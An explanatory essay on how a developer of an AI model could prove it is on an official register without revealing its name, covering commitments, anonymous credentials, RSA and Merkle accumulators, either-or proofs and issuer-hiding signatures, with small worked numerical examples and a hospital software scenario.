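# Proving that an AI model came from a registered developer without naming the developer

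## What the proof would have to show, and to whom

Anonymous proof of origin would let the developer of an AI model prove that it is on an official list of developers without revealing which one it is. The idea is based on a branch of cryptography that dates from the 1980s and is mostly applied to people. Someone can prove that they are over 18, for instance, without giving their name. In AI, it matters mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies can afford to train. No published system does this for AI models, though many of the parts exist.

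Suppose a broker offers a model to a firm that sells record-keeping software to hospitals, and the model summarises patient files better than the one the firm has now. The firm is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a model in its own product or service. Before giving doctors the model, the firm wants to know that it came from a registered developer, meaning one on an official list of developers who have filed with an authority or won its approval. The developer does not want to reveal its identity to the firm.

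Hospitals have already faced a version of this problem, though without the cryptography. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three products for spotting bleeding inside the skull on 3,902 head scans from one Stockholm hospital. All three had European and American clearance. Aidoc let the researchers name it, but the other two vendors asked for anonymity, citing commercial confidentiality. Aidoc's product caught 90.3% of the 176 bleeds, while the unnamed ones caught 61.4% and 63.6%. A hospital reading the study therefore knows that two cleared products missed more than a third of bleeds, but cannot tell whether it owns one of them. The results also show that clearance is a weak guide to quality. For that reason, a developer should be called "accredited", rather than just "registered", only if the authority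 has also judged its quality or safety.

### The cryptographic vocabulary

A model is a set of files holding billions of numbers called weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and a model hash is the string it gives for the weight files. Changing even one weight changes the hash. Hashes are useful because nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash or work back from a hash to its input (Xie, Gai and colleagues, 2024, *A2-DIDM*). But someone who already has the file can recognize its plain hash. If the developer has released the same weights elsewhere under its own name, anyone can hash the public copy and link the model to the developer by comparing the hashes.

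A commitment avoids this by mixing in a random number. *Speranza* (Merrill, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2023), a design for signing open-source software, compares a commitment to a lock box. The sender puts a value inside and hands over the box, and can later supply the key but cannot swap the contents. *Speranza* uses the Pedersen commitment, which relies on two fixed, publicly known elements *g* and *h* of a suitable mathematical group. To commit to a value *x*, the sender picks a random *r* and publishes *c* = *g*<sup>*x*</sup>*h*<sup>*r*</sup>. Because *r* is random, *c* reveals nothing about *x*. To open *c* to a different value, the sender would have to know which power of *g* equals *h*, which is infeasible to compute.

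A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key and publishes the public key. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (Slamanig, 2025) explains that anyone with the public key can then check that a message came from the holder of the matching private key and that nobody has altered it since. The check doesn't establish who that holder is, so a careless employee or a thief who has the private key can sign just as well as its owner. An ordinary signature also reveals whose key was used, because the checker has to know which public key to use, and a public register would show who owns it.

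Some signatures show that the signer belongs to a group without revealing which member signed. *Protecting Privacy in Federated Time Series Analysis* (2024) discusses blood-sugar meters in a diabetes study. The manufacturer gives each meter its own signing key, and a hospital server uses one public key for the whole group to check that a reading came from a genuine meter, without learning whose it was.

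A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It must also be complete, meaning that an honest prover with a true statement always succeeds, and sound, meaning that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Pedersen commitments give a small example. Suppose the commitments *c*₁ and *c*₂ hide the same name *x* using random numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂. Dividing *c*₁ by *c*₂ cancels out the name and leaves *h* raised to the power *r*₁ − *r*₂, where *h* is a fixed public value. The prover can use a standard method to show that it knows this exponent without revealing it. The verifier can then be sure that both commitments hide the same name, without learning the name.

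Cryptographers usually define revealing "nothing else" through a guessing game. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a scheme for proving that a model was trained on a dataset signed by some authority. In its game, an adversary chooses two datasets, and a challenger flips a coin to pick one, fine-tunes a model on it, and gives the adversary the proof. The adversary then guesses which dataset was used. The scheme hides the dataset if the adversary's chance of guessing correctly is at most negligibly better than even. Replacing the two datasets with two registered developers would give a fair definition of the property at issue here, though *ZKPROV* doesn't do this.

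An anonymous credential is a signed statement whose holder can prove facts from it without giving a name or letting anyone link one use to the next. Slamanig traces the idea to David Chaum in 1985 and the first real constructions to the early 2000s. Normally the verifier knows who issued the credential, say a government, but not who is showing it. Issuer hiding conceals the issuer too. As *Differential Trust* (2026) describes it, the verifier sets out which issuers it accepts, and the holder proves that the credential came from one of them without saying which. This is close to what the hospital firm wants, with the developer as issuer and the register as the list of accepted issuers.

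All of these methods hide a developer only within an anonymity set, the group of developers who, as far as an observer can tell, could have made the model. Slamanig points out that a system can satisfy the formal definition of unlinkability with a set of two. If the register lists six frontier developers, an observer who guesses at random without examining the model will be right one time in six.

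### Three claims in one sentence

"This model came from a registered developer" sounds like a single fact. It contains three, and each needs its own evidence:

- A key on the register signed something.
- What the key signed is this model.
- The owner of the key trained the model.

A membership proof, meaning a proof that a hidden item is on a list, shows only that a registered key signed something. The hospital firm could receive a valid proof and still be running the wrong model if the developer signed one set of weights and the broker delivered a cheaper set. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signing the traffic between users and hosted models, has a similar limit. Its signatures show that a trusted issuer vouched for a link between a request and an answer, which the paper calls "a narrower but more realistic claim than proving exact model identity". *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference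 of Models* (2025) describes a more demanding scheme, in which the provider publishes a hash of the model's parameters and sends with each answer a proof that the model behind that hash computed it.

Authorship is even harder to prove. A registered developer can sign an open model that somebody else trained, or a closed one that it stole, and the key will be genuine and the weights will match. Training records are of limited help because they can be forged. Xie and colleagues list ways that someone who holds only the finished weights could do this: construct a smooth path from random numbers to the final weights, start the "training" suspiciously close to the end, or use the finished model as a teacher and let a copy converge on it. They propose a proof of training, a cryptographic proof that the weights result from a stated procedure on committed data. However, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues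 (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, judge that zero-knowledge proofs for runs with trillions of data points and billions of parameters are currently "computationally prohibitive".

That may be acceptable to the hospital firm. If signing a model makes the signer answerable for it, the firm has most of what it needs, no matter who trained the model. But an investigator who wants to know what data the model was trained on would need more than the signature.

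### Who does not learn the name

Existing practice generally hides a name from one party at a time, and nobody in the Stockholm study hid one from everyone. Sometimes only the public doesn't know the name. FIND, a non-profit that evaluates diagnostics, knew which two companies' chest X-ray software it was testing on patients in Malawi and Zambia, but its agreement with them barred it from publishing results that showed how each had performed, according to *A comparison of CXR-CAD software to radiologists in identifying COVID-19*. Names can also be hidden from the evaluator. *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro neutral code names before scoring so that brand recognition would not affect the marks. In other cases, the deployer doesn't know the name. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026)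 examines Ox Alpha, a free model that appeared on the developer platform OpenRouter in August 2026 from a provider "who has chosen to remain anonymous". None of these cases hid the name from the regulator, which is the arrangement in which the most could go wrong.

| Who does not know | Who still can | What the party in the dark still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Deployer, evaluator, regulator | Results for each product, and somewhere to report harm |
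| The deployer | Regulator, perhaps a broker | Proof of registration, a match between the signed model and the delivered one, recall notices, someone to hold liable |
| The evaluator | Whoever arranges the test | A fixed version of the model, and the name once the scores are final |
| The regulator | Perhaps only the developer | Proof of registration, a count of models in use, and a way to reach or unmask the developer after an accident |

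A deployer that trusts the regulator needs only a signed letter, provided the regulator knows the developer's name. The regulator signs a statement that a registered developer made the model with this hash, and the deployer checks the signature. A zero-knowledge proof improves on the letter because the regulator does not have to take part in every sale and does not learn which developer supplies which hospital. Slamanig treats the second advantage as a privacy property in its own right, since a body that issues identities should not see where people use them. For a commercial supplier, that privacy is a real but probably modest gain.

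### Reasons for staying unnamed

The best-supported reason to withhold the developer's name is unbiased evaluation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude score blog posts written by the three models. The posts carried no label, the true label or a false one. The label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post.

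*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) is worth reading for its remedy, but its diagnosis is weaker. Seven models scored three models' answers to 58 questions, with and without the name of the model that wrote them. Naming the model hardly changed scores on factual questions but sometimes changed them a lot on political ones. For example, GLM 5.1, a Chinese model, scored the Indian model Sarvam M 7 points higher on questions about the chip war when Sarvam M was named. However, the study reports 36 pairings of judge and answering model across its broad factual and subjective categories. Three of them pass the usual 5% test for significance, and chance alone would produce about two.

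Evidence also suggests that hiding names is not enough to prevent bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to 200 medical questions. Showing the names made them slightly less likely to favour their own answers, but most of the favouritism was also present when the names were hidden, which suggests that the judges respond to style. A model's style may therefore reveal its developer, however good the proof is.

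Evaluation needs secrecy only until the judges have submitted their scores. Pardasani and Singh propose that each judge publish a commitment, which is a hash of its score mixed with a secret random value, and reveal both inputs after the name is disclosed. This doesn't require a register or a membership proof. According to NDTV, companies that launch models under codenames also want feedback free of brand expectations and some protection for their reputation if the model misbehaves.

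Commercial confidentiality is the reason for anonymity that requires lasting secrecy. The two Stockholm vendors gave this reason, and FIND accepted a similar condition after many developers had withdrawn their COVID-19 products from sale. Patients should like this reason least, because the vendors who stayed unnamed in Stockholm were the ones whose products did badly. One study proves little about motives, but a buyer would be right to wonder whether the vendors stayed unnamed because of those results.

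No one seems to have argued in print for hiding developers' names to keep procurement neutral, so the case for it is an inference. A public buyer might want to compare bids without favouring a famous or domestic firm, and the labelling experiments make that worry plausible. But the buyer has to sign a contract with someone, so it would learn the developer's name when it awarded the contract unless it went through a broker.

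The case of rival states also rests partly on inference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments may need to check one another's compliance with rules on large-scale AI while protecting sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code". It does not list developers' names, but the argument could be extended to them, since a state might want to show that a model came from a laboratory on an agreed list without telling a rival which laboratory to spy on. The extension looks shaky, because the methods that Baker and colleagues favour include attaching devices to chips in known data centres and interviewing staff, and inspectors with that much access will usually know whose facility they are in. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods for AI agreements, leaves open how the United States and China would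 verify each other's enforcement.

### The nearest published work

Repeated searches of the preprint literature found no scheme that lets an AI developer prove it is on a register while hiding its name, though they could have missed a company's internal design or a patent filing. Existing schemes tend to hide other things. *ZKPROV* hides the dataset. *ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023) lets an owner prove that a model is theirs while hiding the watermark, a secret mark inside the model that serves as the evidence. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) describes proofs that an authorised model produced a piece of media, with the weights and the prompt hidden. Xie and colleagues use an accumulator in A2-DIDM to make proofs easier to check, not to hide which member of a group owns the model.

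Speranza comes closest, though it was built for ordinary software. Plans to add signing to two large package repositories, RubyGems and Crates.io, had stalled partly because the signatures would have exposed maintainers' email addresses. In Speranza, the repository publishes a commitment to the identity of each package's owner. A certificate authority issues the signer a certificate containing a second commitment to the same identity, and the signer proves that the two match, using the division shown earlier. Signing and checking each take less than a millisecond. The repository and the certificate authority both know the signer's name, and Merrill and colleagues say that the privacy can fail if an attacker compromises either one.

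Speranza also proves something narrower than what the hospital firm wants to know. It proves that the signer is the hidden owner of a particular package, whereas the firm wants to know that the signer is one of the developers on a list. The usual tool for that is an accumulator, a short value that represents a whole set.

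## Accumulators: proving membership of a list without saying which member

Accumulators date from 1993 and began as a way to save storage. In *One-way Accumulators*, Benaloh and de Mare (1994) imagined people at a cryptography conference who want to recognize one another later. They could all carry a list of attendees, but the list is bulky, and they would have to guard it to keep outsiders from learning who came. A secretary could sign an identity card for each attendee, but a dishonest secretary could also sign cards for people who never attended. With an accumulator, the attendees compress the whole list into one number, and each keeps a second number, called a witness, which proves that their entry is on the list.

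The result must not depend on the order of the entries. Addition has this property but is easy to undo. Benaloh and de Mare therefore used exponentiation modulo *N*, which means raising a number to a power and keeping only the remainder after division by *N*. If *N* is the product of two large primes that nobody knows, reversing this step is believed to be infeasible.

In the 1993 design, a member proved membership by showing both its entry and its witness, which revealed who it was. In *Dynamic Accumulators and Application to Efficient Revocation of Anonymous Credentials*, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya (2002) showed how to prove membership without revealing the entry. They also showed how to add or delete an entry without the work growing with the length of the list. They write that deleting anonymous members had "appeared impossible to achieve", because a verifier who can tell that someone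 is no longer eligible seems to learn something about who it is.

### A register with three developers

Suppose a register gives each developer its own prime number *x*. It also publishes a modulus *N*, which is the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*, and a starting number *g*. The accumulator *A* is *g* raised to the product of all the developers' primes:

*A* = *g*<sup>*x*₁·*x*₂·…·*x*ₖ</sup> mod *N*

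A developer's witness *w* is the same expression without that developer's prime *x*. Raising *w* to the power *x* puts the prime back, so *w*<sup>*x*</sup> = *A*.

With *N* = 1081, *g* = 4 and three developers with the primes 3, 5 and 7, the accumulator is 4<sup>105</sup> mod 1081 = 807. Developer 5's witness is 4<sup>3·7</sup> mod 1081 = 144. To check it, a verifier computes 144<sup>5</sup> = 61,917,364,224, divides by 1081 and gets a remainder of 807.

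An unlisted developer with the prime 13 would need a number whose thirteenth power is 807 modulo 1081. This modulus is so small that anyone can factor it into 23 and 47 and compute the answer. With a large modulus *N*, security depends on the strong RSA assumption: given *N* and a random number *v*, nobody can feasibly find a number *u* and an exponent *e* greater than 1 such that *u*<sup>*e*</sup> = *v* mod *N*. The assumption is called "strong" because it must hold even when the attacker chooses the exponent.

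Forging a witness would break this assumption. Let *X* be the product of the listed primes, and suppose a forger has found a witness *w*′ for an unlisted prime *x*′. Since *X* and *x*′ have no common factor, Euclid's algorithm gives integers *a* and *b* with *aX* + *bx*′ = 1. Raising *w*′<sup>*a*</sup>*g*<sup>*b*</sup> to the power *x*′ gives *A*<sup>*a*</sup>*g*<sup>*bx*′</sup> = *g*<sup>*aX*+*bx*′</sup> = *g*. The forger has therefore found a root of the random number *g*, which we assume nobody can do.

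The entries have to be prime, as Derler, Hanser and Slamanig explain in *Revisiting Cryptographic Accumulators, Additional Properties and Relations to other Primitives*. If the register gave a developer the number 15, the developer could raise its witness to the fifth power and get a valid witness for 3. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya also keep the primes within a range narrow enough for a verifier to reject the product of any two.

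### Removing a developer

Now suppose the register removes developer 7. Because it knows *p* and *q*, it can undo the exponentiation by 7. It computes (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 22 · 46 = 1012 and finds the number 723, because 7 · 723 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1012. Raising the accumulator to the power 723 cancels the 7, so the new accumulator is 807<sup>723</sup> mod 1081 = 739. This equals 4<sup>3·5</sup> mod 1081, the value for a list with only developers 3 and 5.

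Developer 5's old witness no longer works, since 144<sup>5</sup> is still 807. Its new witness should be 4<sup>3</sup> = 64, and it can compute this without the register's help. It knows its own prime, the removed prime, its old witness and the new accumulator. Euclid's algorithm gives 3·5 − 2·7 = 1, and those two multipliers become exponents:

*w*′ = 144<sup>−2</sup> · 739<sup>3</sup> mod 1081 = 867 · 717 mod 1081 = 64

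This works because the old witness 144 is 4<sup>21</sup> and the new accumulator 739 is 4<sup>15</sup>, so the product is 4<sup>−2·21 + 3·15</sup> = 4<sup>3</sup>.

Developer 7 can't use the same method, because no whole-number combination of 7 and 7 adds up to 1. Its old witness, 739, is now the accumulator itself, so its new witness would have to be a seventh root of 739 modulo 1081. Anyone who knows *p* and *q* can compute one: 739<sup>723</sup> mod 1081 = 190, and 190<sup>7</sup> mod 1081 = 739. An official who kept the factors could therefore give a valid witness to a developer that isn't on the public list.

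The register can add a developer without using a secret, by raising *A* to the power of the new prime. Every existing developer does the same to its witness. In Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's scheme, the register keeps a public archive of additions and deletions, and a developer who has missed several changes can process them together by multiplying the primes. The verifier needs only the current value of *A*. Baldimtsi, Camenisch and colleagues (2017), in *Accumulators with Applications to Anonymity-Preserving Revocation*, later built an RSA accumulator into Idemix, a leading software system for anonymous credentials, so the approach works in practical software.

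### Hiding the developer and its witness

To check *w*<sup>*x*</sup> = *A* directly, a verifier has to know *x*, and a public register would show whose prime that is. Sending only *w* doesn't hide the developer either, because the verifier can try each prime on the register. If *w* is 144, then 144<sup>3</sup> gives 262, 144<sup>5</sup> gives 807 and 144<sup>7</sup> gives 72. Only 807 matches the accumulator, so the prime is 5. With 50 developers this would take at most 50 attempts.

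The developer therefore has to hide both numbers and prove that they fit together. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's protocol, in slightly simplified notation, builds on the Pedersen commitment, with *g* and *h* now taken modulo *N*. It works like this:

1. The developer commits to its prime by sending *C*ₓ = *g*<sup>*x*</sup>*h*<sup>*r*₁</sup>.
2. It hides its witness by sending *C*<sub>w</sub> = *w·h*<sup>*r*₂</sup>, where *r*₂, like *r*₁, is random.
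3. Raising *C*<sub>w</sub> to the power *x* gives *A·h*<sup>*z*</sup>, where *z* = *x·r*₂. The developer proves that it knows numbers *x* and *z* for which this equation holds, without revealing either.
4. It sends a commitment to *r*₂ and proves that *z* really is *x* times *r*₂. Otherwise *C*<sub>w</sub> might not contain a genuine witness.
5. It proves that the *x* in the equation is the one inside *C*ₓ, and that it lies in the permitted range. The range matters because *A*<sup>1</sup> = *A*, so anybody could otherwise pass as "developer 1".

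The toy numbers show how well the second step hides the witness. Let *h* = 9 and *r*₂ = 2. Developer 5 sends 144 · 9<sup>2</sup> mod 1081 = 854. The witnesses of developers 3 and 7 are 660 and 739, and both 660 · 9<sup>201</sup> and 739 · 9<sup>242</sup> also equal 854 mod 1081. Any of the three could have sent that number, and even someone with unlimited computing power couldn't tell which one did.

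The remaining steps rely on proving knowledge of an exponent. In the simplest case, the prover shows that it knows the *z* in *y* = *h*<sup>*z*</sup>. It picks a large random number *k* and sends *t* = *h*<sup>*k*</sup>. The verifier replies with a random challenge *c*, the prover returns *s* = *k* + *cz*, and the verifier checks that *h*<sup>*s*</sup> = *t·y*<sup>*c*</sup>. The answer *s* doesn't reveal *z*, because *k* masks it. But a prover who could answer two different challenges for the same *t* could subtract the answers and solve for *z*, so only someone who knows *z* can answer reliably. The prover can also work without a live verifier by using a hash of *t* and a message as the challenge, which turns the proof into a signature that a developer could attach to a file.

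However, the witnesses aren't secret, because anyone who has *g* and the public list can compute 4<sup>3·7</sup> and get 144. A broker with no connection to developer 5 could therefore produce a valid proof of membership. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya prevent this by tying each prime to a membership certificate that contains a secret known only to the member. The member then proves that it holds such a certificate and that the certificate's hidden prime is in the accumulator. A register of AI developers would have to tie each prime to a private key in the same way.

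### Merkle trees and bilinear maps

An accumulator can also be built without RSA, using a Merkle tree, which needs only a hash function. The register hashes each developer's entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the accumulator, remains. A developer's witness is the set of neighbouring hashes that a verifier needs to recompute the path from the developer's entry to the top of the tree.

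For a short register, Merkle witnesses are smaller than RSA witnesses. With 50 developers, the tree has six levels, so a witness is six 32-byte hashes, or 192 bytes. An RSA witness is as long as the modulus, which is 384 bytes for a 3,072-bit modulus. Benaloh and de Mare presented the fixed size of their RSA witnesses as an advantage over Merkle witnesses, which grow with the logarithm of the list's length, but a Merkle witness reaches 384 bytes only at about 4,000 entries. Merkle witnesses are also easy to update, because when the register blanks out one entry, each remaining developer replaces only one hash.

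A Merkle tree alone doesn't keep a developer anonymous, because showing its path reveals its place in the tree. To hide the path, the developer has to prove in zero knowledge that it computed a chain of hashes correctly. Common hash functions scramble bits and lack the algebraic structure of exponentiation, so the proof has to cover thousands of small operations. This is feasible today but takes more work than the RSA protocol.

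Other accumulators use a bilinear map, a function *e* that takes two group elements and multiplies their exponents: *e*(*g*<sup>*a*</sup>, *g*<sup>*b*</sup>) = *e*(*g*, *g*)<sup>*ab*</sup>. This lets a verifier check a multiplication between exponents it can't see. In one version that Derler and colleagues describe, whoever sets up the system picks a secret number *s*, and the accumulator *A* is *g* raised to the product of the terms (*x* + *s*), one for each value *x* on the list. The witness *w* is computed the same way but leaves out the term for the developer's own *x*, and the verifier checks that *e*(*A*, *g*) = *e*(*g*<sup>*x*</sup>*g*<sup>*s*</sup>, *w*).

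Camenisch, Kohlweiss and Soriente designed another version for electronic driving licences in *An Accumulator Based on Bilinear Maps and Efficient Revocation for Anonymous Credentials*. They expected a couple of thousand revocations a day, and a smart card can't perform an exponentiation for each one. In their scheme, an update takes one multiplication or division per change, and an untrusted outsider can do it because it requires no secret key. However, the public parameters need about two group elements for each possible member. They would be large for a country's drivers, but 50 developers would need only 99 elements, or a few kilobytes.

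| Accumulator | Witness with 50 developers | Developer's work after a removal | Trusted setup | Against a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 3,072-bit modulus | 384 bytes | Two exponentiations | Yes, unless nobody knows the factors | Forgeable |
| Merkle tree | 192 bytes | Replace one hash | No | No practical attack known |
| Bilinear map | One or a few group elements, of roughly 50 to 100 bytes each | One exponentiation, or one division in the version by Camenisch and colleagues | Yes | Forgeable |

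In a "trusted setup", someone creates a secret at the start that they could use to forge memberships. The talk *Accumulators for blockchains* mentions two ways to avoid this with RSA-style accumulators. A register could adopt an existing modulus whose makers promised to throw the factors away, though everyone has to believe that promise. Or it could replace arithmetic modulo *N* with class groups, mathematical structures that behave in much the same way but have no secret factors. Either way, the register loses its shortcut for deletions. With 50 developers this hardly matters, because the register can quickly recompute the accumulator from the 49 remaining primes.

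### The size of the modulus

Benaloh and de Mare thought that a 220-digit modulus would comfortably hold about 20 million entries, but a modulus of that size is now far too small. Eric Lu factored a 260-digit (862-bit) number on 3 September 2026 (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number with the AI model Claude and published both factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) judges that ordinary computers still cannot factor 2,048-bit numbers. A register that used a 3,072-bit modulus would have a wide margin against these methods.

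The margin holds only if nobody finds a better method, and that has become harder to rely on. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies support a faster move to post-quantum cryptography standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and which the companies say don't share these weaknesses. That move mostly replaces RSA and elliptic curves, so it is safer to assume that accumulators built on either have a limited life.

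Lattice problems, which underlie several of the new standards, also came into doubt in November, when Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that attacks some structured lattices much faster in theory. However, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that, against the current American standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best older attacks. CIRG saw the findings as evidence in favour of unstructured lattices, which are less efficient. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concludes that lattice-based cryptography isn't broken. To avoid depending on either RSA or lattices, a register could use a Merkle tree, though its proofs would be less efficient.

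A break would damage trust in the register more than it would damage anonymity. In Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's protocol, the values a developer sends carry essentially no information about its prime or witness. Somebody who factored *N* in 2035 could pose as a registered developer from then on, but couldn't work out who had made a proof in 2027. The exception is a scheme with an opener, a party whose key can reveal who made a proof. Each proof then contains the member's identity in encrypted form, so anyone who breaks the encryption can find out who made every old proof.

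### Lists of banned developers

A regulator might prefer to publish a list of banned developers. A developer would then need to prove that it is *not* on the list. Li, Li and Xue (2007), in *Universal Accumulators with Efficient Nonmembership Proofs*, extended the RSA accumulator to do this. They call the result universal because every possible entry has a witness of either membership or nonmembership.

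Suppose the banned developers are 3 and 7. The accumulator of the ban list is *c* = 4<sup>21</sup> mod 1081 = 144, which is also developer 5's witness from the earlier example, since both leave out the 5. Developer 5 shares no factor with 21, so Euclid's algorithm finds 1·21 − 4·5 = 1. From this it gets a non-membership witness with two parts, *a* = 1 and *d* = 4<sup>4</sup> = 256. The verifier checks that

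*c*<sup>*a*</sup> = *d*<sup>*x*</sup>·*g* mod *N*

The left side is 144. The right side is 256<sup>5</sup> · 4 = 4<sup>20</sup> · 4 = 4<sup>21</sup>, which is also 144. Developer 7 can't produce such a pair by this method, because every combination of 21 and 7 is a multiple of 7, so it can't equal 1. Li and colleagues prove that forging a pair in any other way would break the strong RSA assumption. They also give a zero-knowledge version in which the developer commits to *x*, *a* and *d* and proves that the equation holds for the hidden values.

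Absence from a ban list proves little on its own, because a company founded last week or a random prime would also be absent. Li and colleagues therefore have the member prove that the group manager issued a credential for a hidden number and that the same number isn't on the ban list. They argue that this saves work when new members join every hour but revocations happen once a month, because members have to update their witnesses only when the ban list changes. For a register of AI developers, both lists would probably change so rarely that the saving would be trivial.

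An authority that wants to keep its ban list secret faces a more serious problem. Anyone who knows *g* can test a guess about which entries are on the list by computing the accumulator for that guess and comparing it with the authority's. If there are 50 developers and the authority has banned at most two, there are only 1,276 possible lists, which a laptop could try almost instantly. Li and colleagues suggest adding a random extra entry to block such guesses. That works, but Derler and colleagues note that the random entry also counts as a member, so someone who knows it can make a valid membership witness for it.

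Merkle trees can also prove non-membership if the register sorts the entries. A developer shows that two entries are next to each other in the tree and that its own would fall between them. To stay anonymous, it would also have to hide those two entries, since they reveal roughly where its own falls in the alphabet.

### Whether a short register needs an accumulator

Accumulators are designed for long lists. Li and colleagues discuss systems with thousands or millions of users, and Camenisch and colleagues discuss driving licences for a whole population. A register of frontier developers might have only 10 to 50 entries, and a simpler method works about as well at that size.

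The method is an "either-or" proof, which Camenisch and colleagues list among the standard tools. The register publishes the developers' public keys, each of the form *y* = *g*<sup>*k*</sup> in an ordinary group such as an elliptic curve, where *k* is the private key. A developer then proves that it knows the private key for the first public key, or the second, or the third, and so on through the list.

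The developer runs the proof of knowledge for all 50 keys at once and fakes 49 of them. Normally the prover has to send *t* before it sees the challenge *c*. If it can choose *c* itself, it can cheat by picking *c* and the answer *s* first, then computing a *t* that passes the check. The verifier supplies a single number, and the 50 challenges must add up to it. The developer can choose 49 challenges freely, but the total then determines the last one, which it has to answer with its real private key. The verifier sees 50 valid exchanges and cannot tell which was genuine.

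When the challenge comes from a hash that includes a message, the result is a ring signature. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman introduced ring signatures in 2001 as a way to leak secrets. For example, a White House official could sign a document so that readers know some high-ranking official vouched for it, but not which one. Ring signatures need no manager, no special setup and no opener, a party who can identify the signer. A regulator may see the lack of an opener as a defect.

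Such a proof needs two 32-byte numbers for each listed developer, which makes 640 bytes for 10 developers and 3,200 bytes for 50. An RSA accumulator proof with a 3,072-bit modulus contains three commitments and at least five long answers of 384 bytes or more each, so it takes about 3,000 bytes however long the list is. By this rough estimate, the simple method gives a smaller proof until the register has nearly 50 developers. The difference hardly matters when the model's weights may fill hundreds of gigabytes. Checking 50 entries takes about 100 exponentiations, which an ordinary computer finishes in a fraction of a second.

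Upkeep is also simpler, because the register can remove a developer by deleting its key, and nobody else has to update anything. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya acknowledge that removal is "straightforward" in schemes that list every member's key. They object that the work needed for a proof grows in proportion to the number of members, which is a good reason to avoid such schemes for a whole population but not for 50 companies. Either-or proofs over elliptic-curve keys are as vulnerable to forgery by a quantum computer as RSA accumulators are.

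In a ring signature, the signer chooses the list of keys, so a developer could use a list that includes a shell company it controls. The verifier therefore has to check that the proof covers exactly the keys on the official register. With either method, changes to the register can also weaken anonymity. If a developer proves the origin of the same model in March and again in June, the verifier learns that the developer was on both lists, which rules out everyone who joined or left in between.

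Accumulators become useful again if the register lists something more numerous than developers, such as a separate key for every released version of every model. If 50 developers had released 100 versions each, an either-or proof over the 5,000 keys would take up 320,000 bytes, while the RSA proof would stay at about 3,000. The larger proof would be tolerable for a file that a hospital supplier downloads once, but it would be a nuisance if the developer had to attach one to every answer from a hosted model. The longer list wouldn't hide the developer any better, though, because the keys would still belong to only 50 companies.

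## Signing a model under a hidden developer key

A membership proof can show that a particular model came from a registered developer only if it also covers the model hash. Either the developer or a later holder of the model can make such a proof, and who knows the developer's name depends on which of them makes it.

### Anonymous signing by the developer

In anonymous signing, the developer makes the proof. It first needs an anonymous credential from the registrar, the office that runs the register.

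1. The developer picks a secret number *u* and sends the registrar a commitment to it. The registrar checks the developer's filing and signs the commitment without seeing *u*. Slamanig calls this blind issuing. The signed commitment is the credential.
2. The developer computes the model hash *m* from the weights.
3. It prepares a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a number *u* and the registrar's signature on it. It gets the proof's challenge by hashing the opening values together with *m*, which turns the proof into a signature on *m*.
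4. It sends the weights and the proof to the broker, who passes them to the firm.
5. The firm hashes the weights it received and checks the proof against that hash and the registrar's public key.

The firm now knows that a registered developer signed exactly these weights. Neither the firm nor the registrar can tell from the proof which developer it was.

An either-or proof over a public list of keys would also work and is harder for the registrar to abuse. A registrar that issues credentials could give one to a company that isn't on the register, and no outsider would notice. With a public list, the registrar would have to publish the extra key.

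### Issuer hiding by the deployer

The developer can also let someone else hide its name. Suppose the hospital software firm buys a model directly from the developer but treats the developer's name as a trade secret. The hospitals still want to know that the model came from a registered developer.

1. The developer signs *m* with its ordinary private key and sends the firm the weights and the signature.
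2. The firm checks the signature using the developer's public key, which the register lists under the developer's name.
3. The firm gives each hospital *m* and a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a signature on *m* that is valid under one of the listed keys. The proof hides both the signature and the key.
4. The hospital checks the proof against *m* and the register.

A broker could take the firm's place in these steps, and then the firm would learn no more than a hospital does.

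Signing a model under a hidden developer key is issuer hiding with the developer as the issuer. Sanders and Traoré's *Compact Issuer-Hiding Authentication, Application to Anonymous Credential* gives the example of someone who uses a credential from a town hall to prove their age. If the credential reveals which town hall issued it, it also reveals roughly where the person lives.

| Role | Proving one's age | Proving a model's origin |
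|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Town hall | Developer |
| Holder | Resident | Firm or broker |
| Verifier | Website with an age limit | Hospital, regulator or firm |
| Signed content | Date of birth, address | Model hash, perhaps a version number |
| Accepted issuers | All town halls in the country | The register |

The main practical difference from anonymous signing is that the firm keeps the developer's original signature, which names the developer and which anyone can check. If the model harms a patient, a court could order the firm to produce the signature. A thief could also steal it from the firm's files and identify the developer, however good the zero-knowledge proof is.

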